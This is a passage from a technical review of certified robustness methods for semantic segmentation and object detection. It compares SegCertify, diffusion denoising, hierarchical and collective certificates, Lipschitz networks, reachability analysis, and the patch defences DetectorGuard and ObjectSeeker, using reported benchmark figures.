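Fischer and colleagues tested 100 images from Cityscapes, which has 19 scored classes, and 100 from Pascal Context, a set of everyday photographs with 59 scored classes. They trained the base model, an established segmentation network called HRNetV2, on images with noise of σ = 0.25. In some runs they halved each noisy copy's width and height before segmentation and enlarged the result afterwards. The table counts a pixel as "correct" only if its label is both certified and correct.

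| Image size | σ | Copies | Radius | Cityscapes: correct | Cityscapes: abstained | Pascal: correct | Pascal: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.25 | 100 | 0.17 | 88% | 11% | 55% | 22% |
| Full | 0.50 | 100 | 0.34 | 34% | 40% | 17% | 41% |
| Half | 0.25 | 100 | 0.17 | 88% | 6% | 48% | 9% |
| Half | 0.50 | 100 | 0.34 | 86% | 10% | 36% | 21% |
| Half | 0.50 | 500 | 0.82 | 82% | 16% | 30% | 44% |

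The first row is close to the base model's results on clean images without a certificate, which are 91% on Cityscapes and 53% on Pascal Context. Most of the drop in performance comes from training the model on noisy images before certification. The same network trained without noise reaches 97% and 77%.

At σ = 0.5, shrinking the images raises certified accuracy on Cityscapes from 34% to 86%. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, which removes some of the noise before the image reaches the model, but it also removes detail. For the ordinary network on clean Cityscapes images, halving the size lowers accuracy by one point and mean IoU by five. Mean IoU is the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes, so it gives a rare class as much weight as a common one such as road.

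The last row needs more copies because it uses τ = 0.95. Under the union bound, certifying a pixel in a Cityscapes image at that threshold takes 419 copies, even when all of them agree on its label. With 300 copies, Fischer and colleagues found that certified accuracy declined gradually up to τ = 0.92 and then dropped suddenly. The formula predicts this drop, because above about τ = 0.93, 300 copies are too few even if they all agree.

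These shares are far higher than the certified recall for boxes in *Detection as Regression*, which is at most 16%. Much of a street scene is road, buildings and sky, which are probably easy to label even under noise. The radius is also very small for images of this size. A full Cityscapes image has 6.3 million colour values, and at radius 0.17 an attacker who edits the file could change only about 1,850 of them, by one grey level each.

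Certifying a full-size Cityscapes image took 93 seconds on a 2018 graphics card, compared with 0.5 seconds for a single pass of the model. Computing p-values took about 30 of those 93 seconds, in code that Fischer and colleagues had not optimised for speed. A Pascal Context image took 19 seconds. With 500 copies, even a half-size Cityscapes image took 229 seconds.

SegCertify is still slow on more recent hardware. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) reran it on Cityscapes images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, and each image took about a minute. They consider the method unusable where a system must respond in under a second, and propose a network with a limited Lipschitz constant instead.

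Using fewer copies to save time can lower certified accuracy. At radius 0.17, SegCertify reached 85% certified accuracy with 120 passes and σ = 0.2, but only 39% with 60 passes and σ = 0.4. The smaller noise level requires a τ of 0.80 for this radius, and under the union bound a million-pixel image then needs at least 95 copies. With 60 passes, the tester has to use stronger noise, which the model handles badly. The shorter run also saved little time, taking 60 seconds instead of 63.

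### Removing the noise with a diffusion model

As with classifiers, a diffusion model can denoise each noisy copy before the base model processes it. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (Laousy, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) combines a publicly available denoiser with a large segmentation model based on a vision transformer (ViT), without retraining either.

They report a mean gain of 21 points in certified accuracy over SegCertify, across three noise levels on each dataset. The table compares their figures with those for SegCertify at full size, their baseline, and with Fischer and colleagues' own SegCertify results at half size on the same images.

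| Dataset | Radius | SegCertify, full size | Diffusion and ViT | SegCertify, half size (its radius) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 0.17 | 88% | 77% | 88% (0.17) |
| | 0.34 | 34% | 65% | 85% (0.52) |
| | 0.67 | 6% | 47% | 82% (0.82) |
| Pascal Context | 0.17 | 55% | 67% | 48% (0.17) |
| | 0.34 | 17% | 54% | 46% (0.52) |
| | 0.67 | 8% | 28% | 30% (0.82) |

On Cityscapes, diffusion does worse than full-size SegCertify at the smallest radius and worse than half-size SegCertify at all three radii. The half-size results for the two larger radii used 500 copies instead of 100, but they also cover larger perturbations. Much of the average gain therefore comes from comparison with a weak baseline, a network trained at σ = 0.25 and tested at full size with two and four times as much noise. On Pascal Context, diffusion seems to help at the two smaller radii, although part of the gain may come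 from the stronger segmentation model.

The denoiser's advantage is more convincing for a developer who can't retrain the segmentation model. With an HRNet trained without noise, SegCertify certified 18% of full-size Cityscapes pixels correctly at radius 0.17. Adding the denoiser raised this to 58%, and to 78% when the segmentation model ran at a quarter of the original width and height. On the largest images, the denoiser increased the running time from 93 to 131 seconds.

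Small inputs worked best because the denoiser accepts only images of 256 by 256 pixels. A Cityscapes image has to shrink to a quarter of its height and an eighth of its width to fit. A vehicle 40 pixels wide and 20 high becomes 5 by 5, and enlarging the image again does not restore the lost detail.

Because a diffusion model is also a generator, it can generate a plausible scene that omits something in the original. Laousy and colleagues compared removing the noise in a single step with removing it gradually over many. Gradual denoising was slower, and its certified accuracy on Cityscapes at radius 0.17 was 70%, compared with 77% for a single step. In one heavily noised example, it erased a flower pot and a person who was reading. If a denoiser erased a vehicle this way from nearly every noisy copy, SegCertify would certify the background in its place.

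### Falling back to a coarser label

Many abstentions happen because the model's predictions for a pixel are split between related classes. If the model labels a pixel "bus" on 50 of 100 noisy copies, "truck" on 49 and "road" on one, SegCertify abstains, although 99 of the labels are types of vehicle. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) certifies the coarser label in such cases. Its method, AdaptiveCertify, arranges the classes in a tree, with "bus" under "vehicle" and "vehicle" under "dynamic obstacle".

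The method chooses a level for each pixel before the test. It runs the model on 10 noisy copies, averages the class probabilities, and measures the gap between the top two. On Cityscapes, a pixel with a gap of 0.25 or less moves up one level. The method then draws fresh copies for the test, because reusing the copies that determined the level would invalidate the p-values. It adds up the votes within each class at the chosen level and tests the counts as SegCertify does.

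The table shows abstention rates at radius 0.17 for 200 images from each dataset. ACDC contains street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness, and the researchers segmented them with a model trained only on Cityscapes. The class averages weight every class equally, regardless of how few pixels it has.

| Dataset | Classes | SegCertify | AdaptiveCertify | SegCertify, class average | AdaptiveCertify, class average |
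|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 19 | 7% | 5% | 21% | 16% |
| ACDC | 19 | 21% | 16% | 37% | 29% |
| Pascal Context | 59 | 20% | 16% | 27% | 21% |
| COCO-Stuff-10K | 171 | 20% | 13% | 28% | 20% |

The abstention rate falls most on COCO-Stuff-10K, which has the most classes to confuse. It can never be higher than SegCertify's, because merging classes can only add votes.

A lower abstention rate alone would be a poor goal, since a method could label everything "object" and never abstain. Anani and colleagues therefore score each correct certified pixel by how specific its label is. With |Y| classes in total and G of them under the certified label, the score is

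1 − log G / log |Y|.

A single class scores 1. If "vehicle" covers six of the 19 Cityscapes classes, it scores 0.39. The average over all pixels, called certified information gain, rises from 0.89 to 0.90 on Cityscapes and from 0.58 to 0.60 on COCO-Stuff-10K. So the fallback labels many pixels that would otherwise be left blank, but it adds only a little information.

Whether a coarse label is good enough depends on the decision it is used for. Suppose a military model has the classes "tank", "truck" and "ambulance" under "vehicle". At one pixel, 60 of 100 noisy copies give "tank", 39 give "truck" and one gives "road", so the method certifies "vehicle". No perturbation within the radius can make the pixel's majority label "road", which is all a driverless truck needs to avoid a collision. However, the certificate does not rule out a perturbation that shifts votes from "tank" to "ambulance".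 A targeting system needs that distinction and would have to get it from another, uncertified component. The score does not reflect this, because it depends only on how many classes a label covers and not on which confusions are dangerous.

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses SegCertify's rule, with the same threshold, abstention and shared radius, to certify explanations of a model's output instead of segmentation maps.

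### Does conformal inference avoid the union bound?

Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, argue that the union bound makes probabilistic methods scale badly to segmentation. They instead make one statement about the entire output, as Liu and colleagues do for YOLO. Their method builds a region that contains the scores of every class at every pixel for nearly all random perturbations, so it tests only one event regardless of the number of pixels.

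The region gives a range for each class score at each pixel. A pixel is "robust" if the lowest possible score of its original class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class. It is "non-robust" if another class always scores higher, and "unknown" if the ranges overlap.

Keeping the region small is difficult in so many dimensions, and a simple box around the scores is very loose. Hashemi and colleagues therefore collect a set of sample outputs and enclose them in a convex shape. They add a step at the end of the model, called a clipping block, that approximates each new output by a point in that shape. They enlarge the shape to allow for the approximation error, which they measure on separate draws. The method needs no retraining and works with any architecture.

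Hashemi and colleagues describe their perturbations as adversarial, but their result is a PAC guarantee, with the same weakness against a real attacker as the PAC guarantee for YOLO. SegCertify covers every perturbation within its radius, so comparing the two methods directly on certified pixels would be misleading. The union bound also seems a smaller obstacle than Hashemi and colleagues suggest, because it raises the minimum number of copies only from 25 to 75.

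### How a well-certified map can lose a target

SegCertify abstains most often where two classes meet. On Cityscapes, Anani and colleagues found that it abstained on 19.3% of pixels near a boundary and 5.1% of the others. The overall rate was 7.3%, so boundary pixels make up about 15% of the image and 40% of the abstentions. On ACDC, which shows scenes in bad weather, the rates were 35.0% and 20.2%, and only about a sixth of the abstentions were near boundaries. In such conditions, the method also leaves large areas inside objects and surfaces uncertified.

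Most of a small object's pixels lie near its boundary. Anani and colleagues used a margin of 10 pixels to mark boundary regions. If that margin extends to both sides of an edge, an object less than 20 pixels wide lies entirely within it. They report abstentions by class, not by object size, but the class averages are consistent with more abstention on small objects. SegCertify abstains on 7% of all Cityscapes pixels, but the average across classes is 21%. Large, easy classes such as road lower the overall figure. Classes with few pixels have higher abstention rates, probably because their objects are small and the model saw fewer examples in training.

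A vehicle that covers 40 by 20 pixels of a Cityscapes-sized image takes up 800 pixels, or 0.04% of the total. If the method abstains on all of them, the certified share of the image falls from, say, 93.00% to 92.96%. At an abstention rate of 7%, the abstained pixels could cover more than 180 such vehicles.

A stable mistake is harder for an operator to notice than a blank area, because the certificate proves only that a label will not change. If the base model labels a camouflaged vehicle "vegetation" on every noisy copy, the vehicle's pixels easily pass the test. Laousy and colleagues' results for SegCertify on Cityscapes show this on a large scale. At σ = 1.0, SegCertify abstained on only 31% of the pixels, but its certified accuracy was 6%, so more than half of the pixels seem to have had a certified wrong label.

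An attack can also create false targets in the abstained pixels. SegCertify guarantees that pixels certified as "road" keep that label under attack, but it guarantees nothing about abstained pixels, so a perturbation might cause a blank patch of ground to be labeled "tank".

A score computed only on the object's own pixels is more informative. Massena and colleagues certify the false-negative rate, the share of an object's true pixels that the model misses, for polyps in endoscopy images. Their method relies on the Lipschitz constant, but a tester can compute a similar score from SegCertify's output. If SegCertify certifies 500 of a truck's 800 pixels as "truck", all 500 keep that majority label under any perturbation within the radius, since the guarantee covers all certified pixels at once. If it certifies none of them, an attack may be able to erase the truck, even when 93% of the image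 is certified.

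## Can a segmentation guarantee cover the whole map and avoid sampling?

A guarantee can cover a whole segmentation map without sampling if the developer limits how fast the network's scores can change with the image. Certifying a street scene with such a network can take about 0.1 seconds, compared with about a minute for SegCertify. The guarantee bounds the total number of pixel labels an attacker can change, but it doesn't identify which ones, and for small objects the bound quickly becomes too weak to be useful.

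### One perturbation for the whole image

SegCertify tests each pixel against the perturbation that is worst for that pixel, and counts every pixel that fails as lost. An attacker has to choose one perturbation for the whole image, which may not make all of those pixels fail at once, so the count can overstate the damage.

Suppose an attacker can change an image by up to 1.0 in l2 norm. Three pixels lie in different corners, and each keeps its label unless the attacker changes its own corner by at least 0.8. The attacker can break any one of them, so certifying each pixel separately covers none of the three. But the squared norms of changes in different corners add up, so breaking two pixels would take at least 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28, which exceeds the squared budget of 1.0. At least two of the three pixels therefore keep their labels under any attack within the budget.

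This is a collective certificate, a bound on how many outputs a single perturbation can change. It doesn't identify which two pixels keep their predictions, because the attacker chooses which pixels to target.

The gain depends on knowing where in the image each pixel is vulnerable. If the tester knows only that each pixel's label withstands any change shorter than 0.8, wherever that change is, then a single change of length 0.8 might flip all three pixels' labels, and the collective certificate guarantees nothing against it. SegCertify's certificates are of this kind, so combining them does not improve the result.

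### Collective certificates for local models

The first collective certificate came from Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, a paper that originally appeared in 2021. It relies on each output's receptive field, the part of the input that can affect that output. The method works as follows:

1. For each output, use an existing certificate to find the smallest change that might alter it.
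2. Ignore all changes outside the output's receptive field.
3. Use an optimisation program to distribute the attacker's budget over the input so that it alters as many outputs as possible. The outputs that remain are guaranteed to be stable.

The exact optimisation is slow for large inputs because it must count each output as either lost or safe. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore allow outputs to count as partly lost. This makes the optimisation much faster and can only lower the number of outputs guaranteed to be safe, so the certificate remains valid.

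They tested the method on graphs, not images. One model assigned a topic to each of 2,110 papers in a citation network, using information from papers up to two links away. The average certified radius was about 7 deleted attributes in the whole graph with separate certificates, and 352 with the collective certificate. The gain is large because most papers are far apart, so an attacker has to use some of the allowed deletions in each neighbourhood.

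Segmentation models are less suitable for collective certificates because, as Fischer and colleagues point out, modern ones commonly use information from the whole image. If every pixel's receptive field is the whole image, the collective certificate is no better than counting the separate per-pixel certificates.

### Adding less noise near the pixel

Many segmentation models can use the whole image but rely mostly on the area around each pixel to label it. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) presents a certificate for these models. The method divides the image into a grid and runs a separate round of smoothing for each cell, adding little noise in that cell and more in cells further away. This preserves the nearby detail the model needs most while making the cell's predictions harder to change by altering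 distant pixels.

Suppose the grid has only two cells, the left and right halves of the image. To label the left half, the method adds noise with σ = 0.1 to the left and σ = 0.4 to the right. To label the right half, it does the reverse. If a pixel gets the same label on 97.7% of the noisy copies, Φ⁻¹ of that share is 2, and the label is safe as long as

(change in its own half / 0.1)² + (change in the other half / 0.4)² < 2².

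A change of 0.2 in the pixel's own half might break its prediction, but a change confined to the other half would have to reach 0.8. If all pixels have this vote share, an attacker with a budget of 0.25 might break either half, but breaking both would take at least 0.27, so one half always survives. With σ = 0.1 everywhere and the same vote share, the certified radius would be 0.2 for every pixel, so no pixel would be certified at 0.25.

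Schuchardt and colleagues tested this on 100 Pascal VOC images at half size, with a U-Net segmentation network. With noise from 0.15 to 1.0 on a 3-by-5 grid, separate certificates covered no pixels beyond a radius of 0.45. The collective certificate extended this limit to 1.15.

The gain over ordinary smoothing was smaller. With σ = 0.1 everywhere, mean IoU was 46% and the average certified radius was 0.24. Localized noise, with σ from 0.09 to 0.2, raised these to 52% and 0.25. Both methods used 10,240 noisy copies per pixel in that comparison, but localized smoothing needs separate copies for each of the 15 cells, or 153,600 in total. When ordinary smoothing also had 153,600 copies, it was usually better. Localized smoothing was better only for some of the more accurate models, with a mean IoU of 52.4% to 57.8% or above 60.8%.

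On Cityscapes, the researchers tested localized smoothing with a 4-by-6 grid and DeepLabv3, a network that combines information from widely spaced pixels. Even with 24 times as many copies as ordinary smoothing, it gave stronger certificates only for models with a mean IoU below 21%, which are too inaccurate to be of much use. DeepLabv3 may depend too much on distant parts of the image. The researchers also suggest that the noise pattern may not have matched how the network uses the image. They had not trained DeepLabv3 on localized noise, although they had trained U-Net that way.

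Locality clearly helps when the developer enforces it. In another experiment, each image was cut into four tiles, and U-Net segmented each tile without access to the others. Localized smoothing then matched SegCertify's mean IoU and certified larger radii on average. But a model that sees only one tile at a time can't use the rest of the scene to interpret an ambiguous object.

A collective certificate can also count only a chosen set of pixels, such as those of one vehicle. However, a small vehicle usually lies within a single grid cell, where all pixels share the same noise pattern. The attacker can use the whole budget in that cell, so the collective certificate for the vehicle is no better than separate certificates for its pixels.

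### Limiting how far the scores can move

Massena and colleagues obtain a collective certificate without smoothing or locality by limiting the Lipschitz constant of every layer in a network similar to DeepLabv3. The constraint can cover the whole network because segmentation outputs only class scores, unlike detection, where LipSSD left the coordinate layers unconstrained.

If the network's Lipschitz constant is 1, a perturbation of l2 length ε can change the vector of scores for all pixels and classes by an l2 length of at most ε. A pixel's label changes only if another class's score reaches the leading one. If the gap between the two scores, called the margin, is m, the smallest change that closes it lowers the leading score by m/2 and raises the other by m/2. This change has l2 length m/√2.

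Because different pixels have different scores, the squared costs of changing them add up, just as in the example with three corners. The worst case is therefore easy to compute:

1. Calculate m/√2 for each correctly labelled pixel, and set the cost to zero for pixels that are already wrong.
2. Sort the pixels from cheapest to most expensive.
3. Add up the squared costs in that order until the next pixel would take the total above ε².

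No attack within the budget can leave more pixels wrong than this count.

For example, suppose the attacker has a budget of 0.1 and every pixel in a map of 1,024 by 1,024 has a margin of 0.001. Changing each pixel uses at least 0.0000005 of the squared budget of 0.01, so the attacker can change at most 0.01/0.0000005 = 20,000 pixels, or about 2% of the map. Separate certificates would cover none of the pixels, because each pixel's certified radius is only 0.0007.

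Real margins seem to be about this small. On Cityscapes, the guaranteed pixel accuracy fell from 81.8% at a budget of 0.1 to 77.3% at 0.17, a difference of about 47,000 pixels per image. Dividing the extra squared budget among those pixels gives each a radius of about 0.0006. Nearly all of this network's certified accuracy therefore probably comes from the collective argument.

### From pixel accuracy to missed objects

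The same calculation works for other measures of performance. Massena and colleagues bound the following:

- **Pixel accuracy:** the share of correct pixels in the image or in any chosen part of it.
- **False-negative rate:** the share of an object's true pixels that the network misses.
- **Class IoU:** the overlap between the true and predicted regions for one class. The attacker can reduce it by erasing correct pixels or adding false ones, so the method tries every way of splitting the budget between the two.
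- **Stability:** the share of predicted labels that stay the same. This doesn't require the true labels, so an operator can compute it in the field.

The method can also start from a failure and find the smallest perturbation budget that might cause it. For instance, an operator could select a group of adjacent "vehicle" pixels and compute how large a perturbation would have to be to change the predicted labels of 90% of them.

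The bounds for small objects are weak. The table shows the guaranteed IoU for the Cityscapes class "person", which covers a small share of the pixels.

| Attack budget (l2) | Guaranteed IoU for "person" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 47.4% |
| 0.01 | 31.8% |
| 0.025 | 21.2% |
| 0.05 | 11.4% |
| 0.1 | 3.8% |

At a budget of 0.1, the network still labels at least 81.8% of all pixels correctly, but it might miss almost every person. Erasing a small object may take little of the attacker's budget. A vehicle of 800 pixels, each with a margin of 0.001, uses only 0.0004 of the squared budget, so the proof cannot rule out that a perturbation of length 0.02 erases it. An attacker who edits the image file could reach that length by changing 26 colour values by one grey level each.

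The results for polyps in endoscopy images are also weak. At a budget of 0.1, the proof allows the network to miss an average of 61% of a polyp's pixels, and at 0.2 it allows 77%. Yet the average budget at which the proof allows a 70% miss rate is 0.42, so the images seem to vary widely, and a few very robust ones probably raise that average. A buyer should therefore ask for the whole distribution.

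These worst cases may not be achievable against the network, because the proof assumes that an attacker can produce any change of length ε in the scores, and many of those changes may not correspond to any real image. Massena and colleagues ran three segmentation attacks on 500 pet photographs and kept the most damaging result for each image. Accuracy under attack stayed above the guarantee, and the gap widened as the budget grew. They suggest that taking receptive fields into account could tighten the bound.

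### Speed and accuracy compared with smoothing

The Lipschitz network needs one forward pass per image. At a budget of 0.1, SegCertify used 80 passes and guaranteed 83.1% pixel accuracy on Cityscapes, compared with 81.8% for the Lipschitz network. At a budget of 0.17, SegCertify used 120 passes and guaranteed 84.8%, compared with 77.3% for the Lipschitz network.

Massena and colleagues report a speed advantage of about 600 times, but inefficient code probably accounts for much of it. Halving the number of passes hardly shortened SegCertify's running time, so most of that time is presumably spent computing p-values for a million pixels. With 120 copies, a label can have only 121 possible vote counts, so a program could calculate 121 p-values once and look them up for every pixel. That would probably leave an advantage of about 100 times, which is still enough to determine whether a system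 can run live or only in offline tests.

They also applied both methods to the same Lipschitz network, using pet photographs of 128 by 128 pixels. Smoothing needed more than 1,000 copies to beat the Lipschitz bound at a budget of 0.1. SegCertify needed far fewer copies to lead on Cityscapes, so its lead there probably comes from a more accurate base model rather than a tighter proof.

The constraint reduces accuracy. Trained for accuracy alone, the constrained network labelled 92.1% of Cityscapes pixels correctly, compared with 94.4% for the same architecture without the constraint. Mean IoU fell much further, from 64.6% to 51.8%, which suggests that the constraint lowers accuracy most on classes with few pixels.

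Certification probably reduces accuracy by more than that comparison shows. The network in the comparison had margins too small to certify anything useful, so Massena and colleagues trained the certified network with a different setting that gives larger margins but lower accuracy. They do not report the certified network's pixel accuracy on clean images. They also had to exclude standard attention layers, which have no finite Lipschitz constant, so the method does not yet apply to most transformer models.

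### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis leaves the network unchanged and uses a method such as bound propagation to compute a region that contains the network's outputs for a given set of inputs. The tester can then use this region to identify which pixels are sure to keep their labels.

*Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability* (Tran et al., 2021) presents a deterministic verification method for segmentation. The method covers every perturbation in the specified set, but it checks each pixel separately and does not bound the total damage from a single attack. Fischer and colleagues describe the paper's networks as small, and Massena and colleagues describe its datasets as toy examples.

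Network size is still a serious obstacle for deterministic methods. Their running time usually grows with the square of the number of neurons and layers, according to Massena and colleagues. The segmentation networks in the 2022 verification competition had fewer than a million parameters, whereas the HRNetV2 network that SegCertify uses on Cityscapes has about 66 million.

Hashemi and colleagues instead estimate the region from random samples, which gives a PAC guarantee. In an earlier version, they trained a small network to imitate the original and analysed it with a deterministic tool. This worked only when the perturbation affected few pixels, and the tool ran out of time or memory on the larger perturbations in their new experiments. The new version doesn't need that step, and its running time depends mainly on the network's speed and the number of samples.

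| Dataset | Parameters | Output size | Harmless share of perturbations | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung X-rays | 14.8 million | 512 × 512 | 99.9% | 5.6 min |
| OCTA-500 (retinal scans) | 5.5 million | 304 × 304 | 99.9% | 9.8 min |
| CamVid (street scenes) | 12.5 million | 720 × 960 | 99.9% | 18.3 min |
| Cityscapes | 65.9 million | 256 × 512 | 99% | 3.5 min |

With 99.7% confidence, at least the stated share of random perturbations leaves the label of every pixel marked "robust" unchanged. The tests used 200 images from each of the first three datasets. Some perturbations darkened randomly chosen bright pixels, and others changed the whole image within an l2 or l-infinity limit. The Cityscapes tests used a simpler method that puts a separate range around each score, because the more elaborate region gave about the same results there.

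On Cityscapes, they report that SegCertify abstained on 7% of pixels at an l2 radius of 0.17, while their method left 0.06% undecided. At radius 0.82, the figures were 39% and 0.08%.

Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the two guarantees differ, but the numbers still make their method look much stronger than it is, because only SegCertify's guarantee covers perturbations chosen by an attacker. A random perturbation of length 0.82 typically changes each colour value in a Cityscapes image by less than a tenth of a grey level, so it is hardly surprising that the labels stay the same. This also explains why a radius nearly five times as large barely affects their result.

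The paper suggests that robust conformal inference could extend the guarantee to the worst-case distribution of perturbations. That would help if real disturbances differed somewhat from the random ones in the test. It would probably not cover an attacker who always uses the same carefully chosen perturbation, because such an attack differs too much from random perturbations.

### What each method certifies

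The running times below come from different hardware and image sizes, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Method | What it certifies | Model covered | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegCertify | The labels of specific pixels, under every perturbation within the radius, with stated confidence | Smoothed model | About 1 minute |
| Localized smoothing | How many pixels keep their labels, under every perturbation within the radius, with stated confidence | Smoothed model with different noise for each region | 1 to 20 minutes |
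| Lipschitz network | Limits on accuracy, missed pixels or IoU, under every perturbation within the radius | The network itself, specially designed and trained | About 0.1 seconds |
| Deterministic reachability | The labels of specific pixels, under every perturbation in the set | Unmodified network, but only a small one | Rises steeply with network size |
| Sampling-based reachability | The labels of specific pixels, under nearly all random perturbations, with stated confidence | Unmodified network | 3.5 to 18 minutes |

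The certified accuracies of SegCertify and the Lipschitz network measure different things, although Massena and colleagues compare them directly. At radius 0.17, SegCertify's 84.8% refers to specific pixels, while the Lipschitz network's 77.3% is only a total, so the attacker can choose which pixels make up the other 22.7%.

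## What can be certified against a patch that hides an object?

Two methods, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, can prove that a detector will not miss certain objects when an attacker controls a small patch of the image. DetectorGuard guarantees either an alert or a box that touches the object, while ObjectSeeker guarantees a box that touches the object and has the right label. In their standard forms, neither guarantees that the box is in the right place. With a patch covering 1% of the image, ObjectSeeker certified 59% of the objects in Pascal VOC when the patch was far from the object, but only 18% when the patch could lie on top of the object.

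Certificates that limit the norm of a change offer almost no protection against physical patches, because a patch changes a few pixels by a large amount. Chiang and colleagues certified detectors against changes with an l2 norm of up to 0.36. Turning a 50 by 50 pixel region from black to white, which affects only 0.6% of a 640 by 640 colour image, is a change of about 87 (the square root of 50 × 50 × 3), or 240 times that limit. Even turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1.7. An l-infinity certificate would have to allow changes over the full range of brightness, so it would have to cover every possible image.

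### Any content, any position, limited area

Patch certificates use a different perturbation set, which contains every image that differs from the original only within one region of limited size. The attacker chooses the patch's position and content and knows exactly how the defence works. A 32 by 32 patch fits into a 416 by 416 image in 148,225 positions, and the proof must hold for any content at every one.

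Because the proof covers all contents, the tester doesn't need to predict how a patch will look after printing or in different light. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) describes its certificate as over-conservative for physical attacks, since real patches must still work under those conditions. The proof does not cover changes outside the region, such as a shadow or glare that the patch casts on its surroundings, or faint noise across the whole image. A system that faces both patches and faint noise needs a certificate for each.

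The limit applies to the patch's share of the image, which grows as the camera approaches. Suppose an attacker fixes a panel 1 metre square to a vehicle 6 metres long. When the vehicle is 60 pixels long in a 640 by 640 image, the panel covers 0.02% of the image. When the vehicle is 400 pixels long, the panel covers 1.1%, which is too large for a certificate for 1% patches to cover.

Researchers report separate results for patches over, close to and far from the object. One attacker may be able to paint a patch on a vehicle, while another can only leave one on the ground nearby. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) cites earlier experiments in which a physical patch hid an object from the detector even when the patch was far from it.

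### DetectorGuard: an alert when the boxes miss something

DetectorGuard keeps the original detector and adds a second network that looks for signs of objects. If this network finds an object where the detector has drawn no box, the system raises an alert.

The second network must itself withstand the patch. Xiang and Mittal restrict it in two ways:

- Each of its features depends on an area of only 33 by 33 pixels. Neighbouring features are 8 pixels apart, so a patch 32 pixels wide can affect at most 8 features in each direction. That is 64 of the 2,304 features in a 416 by 416 image, or less than 3%.
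- It sets negative scores to zero. A patch can erase the evidence for a truck in the features it reaches, but it cannot produce negative evidence to cancel the rest. If 60 features each add 1 to the score for "truck" and the patch reaches 20 of them, the score cannot fall below 40.

The system then processes each image as follows:

1. The detector draws its boxes.
2. The second network classifies small overlapping windows of the image, and marks each location where the combined score for some object class exceeds a threshold.
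3. The system erases all marks inside the detector's boxes, because those boxes explain them.
4. If the remaining marks form a dense cluster, the system raises an alert and outputs no boxes. Otherwise it outputs the detector's boxes unchanged.

When the detector draws a box where the second network has marked nothing, the system keeps the box. Patch-resistant classifiers are much less accurate than ordinary ones, but under this rule the objects they miss don't affect the output on clean images. Xiang and Mittal could therefore tune the second network to mark background very rarely, even though it then misses many real objects.

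To certify an object, the tester first checks that the detector finds it in the clean image. The tester then computes, for every patch position, the lowest scores a patch there could cause. The object is certified if a cluster of marks remains inside the true box for every position. An attacker can then avoid an alert only by letting the detector draw a box over some of those marks.

The second network limits the results. With YOLOv4 and a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, DetectorGuard certified 24.6% of VOC objects against far patches. When Xiang and Mittal replaced YOLOv4 with a simulated detector that makes no mistakes on clean images, the figure rose only to 28.6%.

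DetectorGuard with YOLOv4 raised a false alert on 4.0% of clean VOC images, which would average one per second for a camera running at 25 frames per second. The rate was 1.7% on KITTI, the driving dataset. An attacker could also trigger alerts on purpose, because setting negative scores to zero stops a patch from cancelling evidence but not from adding it. The system outputs no boxes during an alert, so a single patch could suppress every detection in the scene, and the operator would know only that something was wrong.

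### ObjectSeeker: detecting objects in half an image

ObjectSeeker produces bounding boxes even under attack. It blacks out large parts of the image in many different ways, so that at least one masked copy shows some of the object and none of the patch.

Suppose a 640 by 640 image shows a truck 100 pixels long and 60 pixels high, between columns 300 and 400. The attacker puts a 50 by 50 patch on it, between columns 340 and 390, and the detector no longer finds the truck. ObjectSeeker takes these steps:

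1. It divides the image with 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines, 21 pixels apart. For each line, it blacks out first one side of the image and then the other, which gives 120 masked images.
2. It runs the detector on the original image and on each masked one. One vertical line is at column 336. Blacking out everything to its right removes the whole patch and leaves the first 36 columns of the truck. Suppose the detector recognises the truck from these columns and draws a box around them.
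3. It deletes a box from a masked image if a box from the original image has the same label and covers more than 60% of its area. The original image has no truck box here, so the partial box stays.
4. It groups the remaining boxes that overlap heavily and merges each group into one box. The output contains these merged boxes and all the boxes from the original image.

The output therefore includes a truck box that covers 36% of the truck. Without the patch, the detector would have found the whole truck in the original image. Step 3 would then have deleted the partial boxes from the masked images, because the full box covers them, and left only the full box. This is why ObjectSeeker loses only about one point of AP on clean images.

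An attacker who knows the procedure could try to make the detector draw a false truck box so that step 3 deletes the good one. The false box would have to cover more than 60% of the good box, so it would also overlap the truck. In the example, the good box has an area of 36 × 60 = 2,160 pixels, so the false box would have to cover more than 1,296 of them, or 21.6% of the truck's 6,000 pixels.

In general, Xiang and colleagues prove that some box with the right label covers more than this share of the object:

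(0.6 × area of the good box − area of the good box outside the object) / area of the object

The tester computes this for every patch position, using only masks that remove the entire patch. The object is certified if, for each position, at least one box gives a value above a threshold T. In the main experiments T is zero, so any overlap counts.

The formula can never give more than 0.6, because even if the good box matches the object perfectly, an attacker might replace it with one that covers just over 60% of the object. A user who needs proof that the detector will find at least 70% of a vehicle can't get it from this setting, however good the detector is.

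### What counts as a detection

| | DetectorGuard | ObjectSeeker |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed output | An alert, or a box that overlaps the object | A box that overlaps the object |
| Correct label | Not covered | Covered |
| Position and size of the box | Not covered | Not covered, except in a variant for far patches |
| False boxes | Not covered | Not covered |
| False alerts | Not covered | The system has no alerts |

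Both guarantees are deterministic but much weaker than a guarantee on IoU. A box labelled "truck" that fills the whole frame satisfies ObjectSeeker's certificate for every truck in the image. A box around a neighbouring vehicle can satisfy DetectorGuard's certificate if it overlaps the hidden vehicle.

Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, noting that a developer could replace the alerts in a system like DetectorGuard with frame-sized boxes of every class without reducing its certified recall. ObjectSeeker's merged boxes should be more informative in practice, but the proof does not require them to be.

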